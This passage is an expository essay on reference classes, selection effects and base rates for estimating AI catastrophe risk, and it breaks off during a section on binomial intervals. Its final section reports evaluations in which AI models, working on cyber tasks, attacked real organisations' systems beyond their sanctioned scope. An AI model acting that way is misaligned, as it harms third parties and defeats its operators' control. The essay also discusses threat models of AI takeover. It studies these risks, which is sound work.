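# Reference Classes and Self-Location in Estimating AI Risk

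## Background: reference classes, selection effects and self-location

Estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence are probabilities of events that have happened rarely or never. Forecasters therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the history of other technologies, tests of AI models, expert opinion, and even the fact that people are still here to make forecasts. They have to decide which cases are similar enough to count, and statisticians call this set of cases the reference class. They also have to account for how the evidence was selected before it reached them, and for their own place in the world they are forecasting.

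How likely is it that a given AI developer (an organisation that trains advanced AI models) will have a serious loss-of-control accident within five years? In such an accident, one of the developer's systems acts against its operators' wishes, the operators fail to stop it in time, and it does grave damage.

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the risk of an accident at one AI developer over five years. She looks at companies that run hazardous technology of any kind and finds 2 comparable accidents in 400 company-years (the figures here are made up for illustration). That is 0.5% a year, or about 2.5% over five years. She then narrows the class to young companies whose technology changes every few months and finds 3 accidents in 30 company-years, or 10% a year and about 41% over five years. Finally, she learns that these companies reported an accident only when outsiders had already noticed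 it, and that perhaps half never came to light. Including those accidents would double the yearly rate to 20% and raise the five-year figure to 67%.

### Direct inference and the reference class problem

Direct inference uses the record of a class of cases to assign a probability to a single case. If a share p of Fs are G, and a particular case is an F, then the probability that it is G is p. F is the reference class, and p is the base rate, the frequency of G within that class. Airline passengers reason this way when they board without fear because nearly all flights land safely. The inference assumes that the case is typical, meaning that one can treat it as a random draw from the class.

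A case belongs to many classes. An aircraft on the runway belongs to the class of all aircraft, the class of its own make, and the class of aircraft its airline has flown in the last ten years. Crash frequencies differ among these classes, and no rule determines which one to use. This is the reference class problem, which John Venn described in 1876 with the case of John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, and his chance of living to sixty-one. The survival rate for Englishmen of fifty differs from the rate for consumptives. Hans Reichenbach later named the problem.

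Choosing the narrowest class available doesn't solve the problem, because the narrowest class contains only this aircraft on this flight, which has no record. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, describe the same trade-off for a publisher who wants to predict a book's sales. The class of all hardcover novels gives the best statistics but may be too mixed for a meaningful comparison. Books by the same author seem a more natural comparison, but there are so few of them that the new book's sales could easily fall outside their range. They suggest that books on the same topic might be the best compromise, which is sensible but still a matter of judgment.

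The philosopher James Franklin has defended another reply, which is to choose the class from the data by finding the features that covary with the outcome and using the cases that share all of them. This works reasonably well for house prices, since thousands of sales show that the number of bathrooms matters and the owner's eye colour doesn't. It works much less well where accidents are so few that nobody can tell which features of a developer covary with them. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* similarly argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. A forecast of whether AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity is clearly an individual case.

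One might hope that all this troubles only frequentists, who define probability as frequency in a class. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the other main interpretations fall prey to it as well. The aircraft shows how:

- On the classical interpretation, probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the outcome occurs, and somebody has to choose how to divide up the cases. "It crashes or it doesn't" would give one half.
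- On the logical interpretation, probability measures how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. "This is an aircraft" and "this is an aircraft of that make" may support "this will crash" to different degrees.
- On the propensity interpretation, probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and the same flight is an instance of many kinds of set-up.
- On the subjectivist interpretation, probability is a degree of belief. As soon as a subjectivist adds that beliefs ought to follow the known frequencies, she has to say which frequencies.

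A subjectivist can avoid the reference class problem by requiring only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. But consistency alone permits almost any estimate of the risk from AI and gives no reason to act on one rather than another. Devanesan (2023) makes this point about medicine in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. He argues that calling a patient's probability a degree of belief does not remove the difficulty, because the doctor still has to decide which objective considerations should constrain that belief.

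### The outside view and the inside view

Forecasters take the outside view when they predict from the record of similar cases, and the inside view when they reason from the details of the case itself. In 1977, Kahneman and Tversky called these the "external" and "internal" approaches. They attributed the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long projects take, to the internal approach. A builder who thinks through the job sees that a strike, a late delivery and freak weather are each unlikely. The chance that at least one of them happens may still be substantial, and people are bad at judging that combined chance intuitively. A builder who asks how long such projects usually take doesn't need to list every way the plan could fail.

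*Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the best-known example from a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from a comparable stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years to finish. The expert had not connected this knowledge to their own estimate, which was in the same range as everyone else's. The team finished about eight years later.

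This example supports the outside view, but it is an easy case because the expert could recall a class of similar teams and could think of no way in which his own team was better. Kahneman and Tversky accept that many predictions, such as the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, lack such a class. Sometimes it helps to compare a different quantity. For example, the percentages by which two unrelated inventions exceeded their budgets may be comparable even though their costs are hard to compare.

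Where a forecaster has both a class and some knowledge of the case, Kahneman and Tversky give a formula for combining them:

estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, so it measures how useful details of this kind are for prediction. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books in its category average 4,000, and ρ is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. If the editor used a class with an average of 6,000 instead, the estimate would rise by 800 to 9,600, which is 40% of the increase in the average. With ρ at 0.1, the estimate would rise by 90% of that increase. The forecast therefore depends more on the class when the details of a case are less predictive. For unprecedented events, nobody has a record of predictions from which to measure ρ.

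The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes that the two terms also have several related senses, and that Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 replacing the terms with less ambiguous ones. Readers learn little from an appeal to "the outside view" on AI unless the writer names a reference class.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Forecasters rarely start from nothing, so they need a rule for how far new evidence should move a probability they already hold. Bayes' theorem is that rule. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, its odds form is:

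P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The bar means "given". In words, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that a developer has weak safety controls. Suppose also that a developer with weak controls has a 60% chance of an incident in a year, that one with sound controls has a 20% chance, and that both publish every incident. A published incident then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2, or 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 4 and the probability to about 43%. A year without an incident has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.8, or one half, which lowers the odds to 1 to 8 and the probability to about 11%.

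### Selection effects

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the way we get evidence favours some cases over others. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* gives the example of someone who catches a hundred fish from a pond, all longer than six inches, and wonders whether the pond holds any much smaller ones. If the net can't hold small fish, the catch is no evidence either way.

Compare the hypothesis that no fish is shorter than six inches with the hypothesis that a tenth of them are. If the net took fish at random, a catch of a hundred fish, all at least six inches long, would be certain on the first hypothesis and have a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 38,000, on the second. The likelihood ratio would be about 38,000, and the odds in favor of the first hypothesis would rise by that factor. If the net catches only fish at least six inches long, the catch is certain on both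 hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Cases missing from a sample are sometimes the informative ones. In *Observer selection effects*, Sandberg recounts how the statistician Abraham Wald advised on where to armour aircraft in the Second World War. Analysts had counted bullet holes on the planes that came back. Wald recommended armouring the areas without holes, because planes hit there had mostly not returned.

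The same correction applies to the developer whose controls may be weak. Suppose weak developers publish only half of their incidents, while sound ones publish all of theirs. The chance of a published incident is then 30% for a weak developer and 20% for a sound one, so the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5 and a published incident raises the probability of weak controls only to 27%. A year with no published incidents is also less reassuring, since it lowers the probability to 18% instead of the 11% expected under full publication. The forecaster needs the probability that the evidence would have reached her under each hypothesis, which can differ a good deal from the probability of the underlying event.

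### Self-locating belief

In each of these examples, someone outside the sample could describe how cases got into it. The fisherman can measure his mesh, and Wald's colleagues knew that some planes hadn't come home. A review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts ordinary bias of this sort, such as in the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll that under-represented Roosevelt's supporters, with selection that arises from the preconditions for being an observer. Bostrom says that the limits of our instruments filter our data, and so does the requirement that somebody exist to have the data.

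That second filter involves self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) discusses an example from the philosopher David Lewis about two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each god knows every fact about their world but doesn't know which of the two he is.

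A forecaster could face a similar problem about her own place in time. She might know how many people would ever live in each of two possible histories, one short and one long, and still not know what she can infer from being alive now. No sampling procedure selected her from a population, so she can't derive a likelihood from one. She needs a further assumption about how to treat her own existence, and philosophers disagree about which to use. Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she were a random member of all actual observers in her reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, she gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers in her position exist.

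Most evidence about AI risk doesn't require reasoning about self-location. When a developer withholds an incident report, or a survey reaches only people with a strong interest in the subject, the distortion may be severe, but an outsider could in principle discover it and correct for it. "I am one of these observers" is evidence in its own right only in arguments from our place in history and in some arguments from humanity's survival so far. Treating publication bias as an anthropic puzzle makes it seem more fundamental than it is, and may discourage people from asking for the missing reports.

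### Three quantities

Even with a well-chosen reference class and a known selection process, we can estimate the wrong quantity. Three quantities are easy to confuse in discussions of AI risk.

The rate of bad behaviour per test run is the number of runs in which a model misbehaves divided by the total number of runs an evaluator carried out. (An evaluator is a person or organisation, inside or outside the developer, that tests models for dangerous abilities or behaviour.) The share of developers affected is the fraction with at least one such case. Suppose the rate is 1 in 10,000 at every developer and runs are independent. A developer that makes 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case. One that makes 100,000 runs should expect about ten cases and has roughly a 1 in 22,000 chance of seeing none. So the share of developers with a known case can be close to zero or close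 to 100% at the same rate per run, depending on how much testing they do.

A catastrophe for humanity here means an outcome that kills most people or permanently ends human control of the future. One simple path to it has three stages: a system misbehaves seriously outside a test, its operators fail to contain it, and the damage spreads to the whole world. The probability of that path is the product of the probability of each stage given the ones before. If serious misbehaviour has a probability of 90%, and the later stages have probabilities of 1% and 0.1%, the product is about 1 in 110,000. If each later stage instead has a probability of 20%, the product is 3.6%, which is 4,000 times higher. Counts of misbehaviour in tests bear mainly on the first stage, so a forecaster needs other sources for the probabilities of the later two.

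## Base rates from history

Researchers have tested whether starting from a base rate makes forecasts more accurate for political events and for construction projects. Both sets of results favour base rates, but they come from conditions very different from those facing someone forecasting an AI catastrophe.

### Geopolitical forecasting

Between 2011 and 2015, the US intelligence community sponsored four tournaments in which university teams competed to predict political and economic events. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a randomised experiment on training that one team, the Good Judgment Project, ran with its volunteers.

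The researchers randomly assigned new volunteers to a control group or to a training module that took less than an hour. The module taught forecasters to look for reference classes and base rates, average independent estimates, adjust their beliefs in proportion to new evidence, and watch for common biases. Both groups then chose what to forecast from a pool of 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date.

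The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the one that didn't. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that occurs scores (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08. One who gives it 50% scores 0.5, and the worst possible score is 2.

Forecasters given an hour of training did better than untrained ones in all four years. Their scores were 10% better in the first year, then 12%, 6% and 7% (the paper's abstract gives the range as 6 to 11%). The analysis covers only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so the results could be misleading if the training affected who kept going.

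It's harder to say how much of the gain came from base rates. In the first year, another group of volunteers learned scenario thinking instead, by challenging assumptions, identifying causes and imagining the best and worst cases. They improved by 11%, about as much as the group that learned about base rates. The randomised comparison therefore supports this general kind of training, but doesn't show which lessons in it helped.

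In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of ten principles they had used to explain a forecast. Only the use of comparison classes was significantly linked to better scores. The researchers standardised scores within each question, so the link probably isn't just due to people using comparison classes on easy questions. But forecasters chose when to use one, and those who look for a comparison class may be better forecasters in other ways too.

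### Construction projects

Reference class forecasting is a way to set budgets using the outside view. A planner collects finished projects of the same type and calculates the percentage by which each exceeded its original estimate. She then raises the new project's estimate by a percentage that would have covered the overruns on a chosen share of those projects. Suppose a planned railway is estimated to cost $1 billion, and 80 of 100 past railways exceeded their estimates by 60% or less (these figures are made up). A planner who accepts a one in five chance of going over budget would set the budget at $1.6 billion.

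The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* says a 2004 report made the method the standard way to adjust cost estimates for British transport projects. The American Planning Association endorsed it in April 2005, according to Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management*. The cost overruns it is meant to correct can be large. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues' 2025 review of 61 articles, *Reference class forecasting*, cites averages of 40% for rail, 96% for dams and 157% for the Olympic Games.

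*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, a study of 107 major projects, found that the average overrun fell from 38% to 5% after planners began using reference class forecasting. Part of the drop comes from larger budgets, which are harder to exceed even when the projects cost just as much to build. This is still an improvement in forecasting, because the goal is for the estimate to match the cost. But the study compares earlier projects with later ones, so it can't rule out that other changes over the same period contributed to the drop.

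Most of the comparisons that Cantarelli and colleagues review also favour the method, with some exceptions. In Turkey, a study of 420 building projects found that it gave the best forecasts at an early stage, but that statistical models using project details did better once the design was complete. In Iceland, a study of transport projects found no clear reason to adopt it, perhaps because existing estimates were already fairly accurate. Some critics also dispute the method's diagnosis of overruns, which they attribute more to complexity and honest error than to optimism. They point out that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic.

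A forecasting method can be right on average and still add little in a single case. *Synergies Strategies for Cost Contingency* (2026) compares reference class forecasting with a probabilistic risk analysis on 33 infrastructure projects. Reference class forecasting had an average error of −1.25% or −7.53%, depending on how cautious an allowance the planners chose, while the risk analysis had an average error of −17.16%. Yet reference class forecasting was closer in only 18 of the 33 projects. Overestimates cancel underestimates in these averages, so a small average error is much more useful to a government paying for hundreds of projects than to someone with only one.

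### Why these results may not carry over

Railway projects and tournament questions recur and resolve soon, so a forecaster can assemble a reference class, test it on new cases, and find out whether she was wrong. A planner who chooses a bad class of "similar" railways will discover the mistake from the next fifty railways. Nobody has a record of finished AI catastrophes against which to test a class, and someone who makes a forecast for 2070 will get no feedback for decades.

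Defenders of base rates can fairly reply that many tournament questions also looked unique. In 2015 no country had ever left the eurozone, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit would also have been a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced currency conversion. But Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) use the same example in discussing how people can state beliefs "when reference classes do not exist". Whether an event has a reference class seems to depend on how loose a resemblance one accepts, though forecasts about Greece, at least, could be scored soon afterwards.

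The tournaments and the construction record therefore give some reason to look for base rates even in unpromising cases, but they don't show how accurate the resulting estimate will be when nobody can check the reference class.

### Reference classes for an AI catastrophe

In 2023 Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, assembled reference classes for catastrophe from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people in every area. He thought nobody had tried this before, and he called the result a rough exercise that required many judgment calls. He estimated the probability that such an AI causes human extinction and the share of humanity's resources it ends up controlling.

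His fifty-year figures for extinction are:

| Reference class | What he counts | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known extinction threats | Chance of human extinction from asteroids, biological weapons and so on | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of extinction per invention or category | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
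| AI systems so far | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Defective products | Share with a serious or fatal defect | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |

(In the row for AI systems, the geometric mean is above the top of the range, which is impossible for a true average. The 0.104% is also his ten-year maximum, so he probably forgot to scale it up.)

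The class of more capable species gets the most weight. Its estimate starts at 50%, because about half of all species of megafauna (large animals) died out soon after humans arrived. Counting genera, which are groups of related species, gives 67%, the top of the range. But humans are unusual among the great apes, since the others are intelligent too and, as far as he knows, none of them has driven another species to extinction. If the class is all eight species of great ape, the average species eliminated 50%/8, or 6.25%, of the megafauna. If it is all 450 or so species of primate, the figure is 0.11%, lower than the original 50% by a factor of about 450, even though the extinctions are the same.

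He also includes invasive mammals, which bring new abilities to a place even if they aren't especially clever. Each mammal predator introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. Introduced herbivores had no effect, which accounts for one of the zeros in the range.

He then has to decide how fast an AI would act. If it changed the world at the pace of a biological species, fifty years would be too short for most of these extinctions, so he sets the human-based figures to zero. If the amount of computation sets the pace, an AI might get through the equivalent of human history in those fifty years, so he leaves the figures as they are.

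Freitas-Groff argues that animals can tell us something about AI because many arguments for AI risk are about intelligence in general. One of them holds that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent a reason to protect itself and acquire resources. If that is true, we should see signs of it among intelligent animals. He cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. So the animal record supports worry about AI only if the human case is the relevant one.

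Turning a share of species into a probability for humanity also assumes that humanity is a random draw from the species that met a more capable newcomer. The probability could be lower because humans are far more numerous and adaptable than mammoths were, or higher because humans may compete with AI for resources more directly than mammoths competed with humans. Other human species might be a closer match. In reply to a reader's comment, he explained that he had looked into them and thought that perhaps one of about eighteen, or about 6%, had died out because of *Homo sapiens*. He found the evidence too unclear to treat them as a separate class, but he gave the species class more weight because of it.

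The class of threatening inventions poses a different problem. No invention has caused human extinction, and a simple frequency would be zero however short the record. He therefore starts from a standard prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which works as if the record already held half an extinction and half a survival. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimate is:

0.5 / (n + 1) = 1 / (2 + 2n)

He gets 5% when he groups the inventions into categories, which corresponds to n = 9, but 0.6% when he counts the same inventions one by one, which corresponds to an n of about 81. The prior also matters a good deal. A uniform prior, which treats every extinction rate as equally likely beforehand, gives 1/(n + 2), so nine categories would yield 9% instead of 5%.

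He also asks how high the rate could be before the record became really surprising. If each category had a 40% chance of causing extinction, nine in a row would pass without one about 1% of the time. Nine harmless categories are therefore weak evidence against even quite a large risk. (That calculation also ignores the fact that nobody would be around to record an extinction, which is a problem for any argument from survival.)

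For AI systems so far, the base rate depends on who counts as a developer. About 11% of major AI companies had a reported "critical" incident, one that killed or nearly killed many people or seriously disrupted a country. Among all AI companies founded since 1982, the share was 0.03%, over 300 times lower. These figures are shares of developers affected, not probabilities of a catastrophe. One researcher tried to estimate that probability by fitting statistical distributions to the death counts and extrapolating to 8 billion deaths, but none of the distributions passed a test of fit, and he considers the result uninformative. The data are also old, since the count of companies comes from a 2022 report.

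Product defects show how much a base rate depends on how the outcome is defined. The rate at which cars go wrong could mean the share of models recalled within fifty years of production, which is about 58%, or the chance that a defective component kills its owner, which by one estimate is around 3 in a billion.

### How the averaging rule changes the estimate

Freitas-Groff combines all these figures by starting with equal weights, reducing the weight of estimates that largely duplicate each other, and occasionally making exceptions for classes he finds especially convincing. He gives the most weight to the class of new species, less to known extinction threats, and far less to the other classes. He then reports two kinds of average.

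The arithmetic mean multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results. The geometric mean works with odds. It multiplies the odds together, each raised to the power of its weight, and converts the result back into a probability. With weights w and odds o:

arithmetic mean = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × …

With equal weights, the three figures for megafauna above (50%, 6.25% and 0.11%) have an arithmetic mean of 18.8%, nearly all of it from the first figure. As odds they are 1, 0.067 and 0.0011. The geometric mean of these odds, the cube root of their product, is 0.042, which corresponds to a probability of 4.0%. If the smallest figure were ten times smaller, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the probability from the geometric mean would fall by about half, to 1.9%.

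Large probabilities thus dominate the arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean gives every factor of ten the same influence whether it separates 50% from 5% or 0.005% from 0.0005%. The further apart the estimates are in such factors, the more the two averages differ. For extinctions after the arrival of a new species, they are 6.69% and 0.524%, a ratio of about 13. (A more detailed section of the same document gives 8.24% and 0.907% for the same fifty years, a ratio of 9.)

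For the share of resources that a newly capable species controls, the means are 5.99% and 0.0141%. They differ by a factor of about 420 because the estimates range from 50% down to less than one in ten billion. Some of that spread comes from the choice of what to measure. Humans use about half of the world's land, but they and their domesticated species make up 0.016% of its biomass. Neither is obviously the right measure of control.

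Across all the classes, his arithmetic mean for extinction is about 3.8%, more than a hundred times his geometric mean of about 0.03%. A reader who sees only one of these numbers could easily conclude that the historical record is enough to decide whether the risk is serious.

The right rule depends on what the estimates represent. If exactly one class is the correct guide, and the weights are our probabilities for which one it is, then the laws of probability require the weighted arithmetic mean. A 10% weight on a class with a 50% rate then makes the total at least 5%, whatever the rates in the other classes. A forecaster who wants a lower total has to argue that this class deserves less weight.

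If the estimates are instead noisy readings of the same quantity, as when several experts give their opinions, the case for the geometric mean of odds is stronger. When new evidence has the same likelihood ratio for every expert, multiplying each expert's odds by that ratio before pooling gives the same result as multiplying the pooled odds by it afterward. But a single estimate of zero makes the whole average zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next most extreme value. The result then depends on how small that value is.

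Reference classes such as mammoths and recalled cars seem to measure different things more than they measure one thing badly, so the arithmetic mean looks like the better default here. But the mean requires weights that someone is prepared to defend as probabilities, and he says his are intuitive.

Even a perfect average would not exactly match the probability of an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe need not involve extinction, because people could survive but permanently lose control of their future. AI control of resources would not always be catastrophic either, because an AI might manage half the economy on human instructions. He therefore expects the risk of existential catastrophe to fall somewhere between his estimates for extinction and for AI control of resources. His estimates cover the fifty years after superhuman AI arrives, so a forecast for 2070 also has to allow for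 the chance that it arrives later or never.

### Reference class tennis

People who disagree about AI risk often use different reference classes. Some compare AI to earlier technologies, and say that people feared many of them but none has ended humanity. Others compare it to more capable species, which they say tend to harm the species around them. Critics call this "reference class tennis" and complain that it leads back to the clash of intuitions that base rates were supposed to replace.

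Freitas-Groff accepts some of this, but replies that some classes are more plausible than others and that the spread of results still gives some information about the reasonable range. He adds that the exercise shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. By his figures, anyone who uses history to put the risk of extinction at several per cent is relying mainly on new species or a short list of inventions, while anyone who puts it below one in ten thousand is relying on asteroids and similar threats.

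That is useful because it gives people something better to argue about, but it doesn't settle the argument. Whether an AI is more like an invasive species than an asteroid depends on how the AI would behave, which is a question for the inside view. He thinks that known threats probably give too low a figure, because an AI, unlike an asteroid, could pursue goals.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has made a related complaint, that people say "outside view!" to end a conversation. Freitas-Groff agrees that this is a misuse and recommends starting with base rates. A forecaster would then adjust them with likelihood ratios for whatever else she knows.

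### The argument that no class is informative

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more radical objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that no existing reference class can support a numerical estimate of the risk of extinction from AI.

They begin with the idea that past cases support a good estimate only to the extent that the process behind them resembles the process behind the new case. For a coin toss, past tosses are an excellent guide. For car accidents, an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which is accurate enough for business. Geopolitical events are harder to estimate, and extinction from AI is harder still. They consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as possible reference classes.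 In their view, none of these is evidence about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

They contrast AI with asteroids. No asteroid impact has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. Because impact frequency varies regularly with size, astronomers can extrapolate to large impacts and estimate what size would be catastrophic. No comparable physical law connects small AI accidents with large ones. Freitas-Groff ran into this difficulty when he tried to extrapolate from AI incidents.

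Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts as an academic activity or an aid to private decisions, but they are especially concerned with public policy. A government that restricts the release of AI models burdens people who may not share its fears. Narayanan and Kapoor think it owes those people a better justification than a forecaster's hunch.

They describe the lack of a reference class as "a matter of degree, not kind". If so, a class can be a poor guide without being worthless. It might, for example, give a reason to reject both 99% and one in a billion. Their examples seem to meet this weaker standard at least in part. The animal record shows that a more capable newcomer can eliminate many species and that most newcomers don't. Someone who knew nothing about the subject would learn something from that, but much less about whether the figure for AI should be 0.5% or 7%.

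Another reply is that people who refuse to choose a reference class still have to act, and that their actions imply a probability. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, and a government values avoiding the catastrophe at $10 trillion. The measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.1%. A government that rejects it because no reliable estimate exists is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%, and it has no more evidence for that figure than the forecasters have for their estimates.

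This is a good reply to anyone who treats "no estimate" as if it meant "no risk". It works less well against Narayanan and Kapoor, who could say that governments must also justify a policy to the public, and may decline one they can't justify even if the calculation favours it. The fact that everyone has an implicit prior also doesn't make a prior based on mammoths more accurate.

Forecasters can also combine several classes and state the weight they give each. Using the arithmetic means in the table above, a forecaster who gives 50% weight to new species, 30% to known threats and 20% to inventions gets an estimate of 4.1%. Another who gives the same classes 5%, 80% and 15% gets 0.9%. They can then see that they disagree mostly about the relevance of new species, and can argue about that.

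A forecaster can also use the mixture to express the objection that none of the classes fits. If the first forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI resembles nothing on her list, the list gets half the weight and contributes 2.1 percentage points. The other half could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points, so the total lies between 2.1% and 52.1%. She can narrow that range only by reasoning about AI itself. The more seriously one takes Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, the less the historical classes constrain the estimate. But it could then be higher or lower, so the objection gives no particular support to a low estimate.

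### Many predictions and single cases

If history can't settle the choice of reference class, more data and better statistics might. A 2025 result by Roth and Tolbert shows under what conditions they would.

Roth and Tolbert consider two models that assign probabilities to many individuals, such as the probability that each hospital patient will need readmission. Both models match the observed frequencies in every reference class that anyone has thought to check, yet they give very different predictions for many of the same patients. Roth and Tolbert show that the data can still be used to choose between the models, because the patients on whom the models disagree form a new reference class.

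Suppose that for 1,000 of 10,000 patients, model A predicts a 30% chance of readmission and model B predicts 10%. We can treat those 1,000 patients as a class and count how many are readmitted. If 290 are, model B's predictions for this group are 19 percentage points too low, and raising them by 19 points corrects the error. Whatever the count, at least one model would be off by 10 points or more, because their predictions are 20 points apart.

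The general argument has the same steps. Suppose the two models differ by more than ε on at least a share ε of all cases. Either the cases where A is higher or the cases where B is higher must make up at least a share ε/2 of all cases. On that group, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so the true frequency must differ from at least one of the averages by more than ε/2. Correcting that model lowers its squared error by an amount of order ε³. Because squared error can't fall below zero, the corrections must stop after on the order of 1/ε³ rounds, and by then the models almost agree on almost every case.

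In one example, the models start with a squared error of at most 0.1 and are meant to end up within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of cases. Reaching that point takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 data points, which is manageable for a large health system. The modelers needn't agree at the start about which classes matter, because each disagreement between their models gives them the next class to check.

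None of this determines the probability for one patient. Suppose the models disagree only about Alice, and one gives her a 30% chance of returning to hospital while the other gives her 10%. Both outcomes are possible on both models, and a single case provides no frequency that could show which model was wrong.

Anyone forecasting the risk of catastrophe for humanity is in Alice's position. Two forecasters who put the risk at 0.5% and 7% disagree about a single case, and they can't collect 34,000 other worlds with superhuman AI and count the catastrophes. But they can look for narrower questions where their reasoning leads to different answers and data are plentiful. If one expects AI models to evade their operators' controls far more often than the other does, thousands of test runs could show who is closer.

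## Incident counts from tests of AI models

In the summer of 2026, two evaluators published counts of incidents from their tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In these incidents, models acted against real computers, companies or people instead of the practice targets. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its old test records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began its search when its security team noticed unusual data transfers.

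Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports 6 affected runs among 141,006, where a run is one attempt by a model at one task. AISI's *Incident Report* reports 10 among 122. The rates are 4.3 and 8,200 in 100,000, so AISI's is about 1,900 times as high. A forecaster who applied these rates to a million ordinary sessions would expect about 43 incidents using Anthropic's rate and 82,000 using AISI's.

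### What each evaluator counted

The two reviews differ in almost every condition that might matter. AISI describes most of its set-up, and OpenAI (2026), whose model was used, describes the instructions AISI gave.

| | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the total | Cyber tests in which Claude could have obtained internet access | Every run of one exercise comparing two simulated networks |
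| Task in the affected runs | Break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden "flag" | The same kind of task |
| Internet access | Open by mistake in the affected runs | Open on purpose in all runs |
| Instructions | Said there was no internet access; set no limits on where to look for the flag | Named the networks in scope and some systems out of scope; gave no rules for using the internet |
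| Safeguards | Misuse filters off in the affected runs | Misuse filters off |
| Models | Claude models only | Seven models, from more than one developer |
| What counted | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems | Any unsanctioned action aimed at real people or organisations |

Internet access probably explains much of the gap. All 122 of AISI's runs had a working connection. Anthropic's total covers runs in which Claude could have obtained one, and the July post doesn't report in how many it did. Anthropic's rate among runs with a connection would be about the same as AISI's if only 73 of the 141,006 runs had one, and 0.06% if 10,000 did.

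The evaluators also counted different events. Anthropic counted successful break-ins, whereas AISI included failed attempts and says the attempts it found were unsuccessful. AISI's count might therefore have been much smaller than 10, perhaps zero, if it had used Anthropic's standard.

The tasks may have differed in difficulty too. AISI found that it had misconfigured the instructions in several runs, which led the model to conclude wrongly that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, although some models broke rules even when they had everything they needed.

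Finally, runs have no standard length. Anthropic's affected runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a model has many more opportunities to do something wrong in 30 hours than in ten minutes. A rate per hour or per action would be easier to apply to other settings, but neither evaluator gives one.

### Exact intervals and the rule of three

Even without these differences, an observed rate would only be an estimate of the underlying one. Suppose that n runs are independent and that each has the same probability p of an incident. The probability of exactly i incidents is then:

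P(X = i) = C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. If an evaluator observes k incidents, the exact 95% binomial interval contains every value of p for which k would not be surprisingly high or low. The interval runs from the value of p at which k or more incidents would have a probability of 2.5% to the value at which k or fewer incidents would have that probability.

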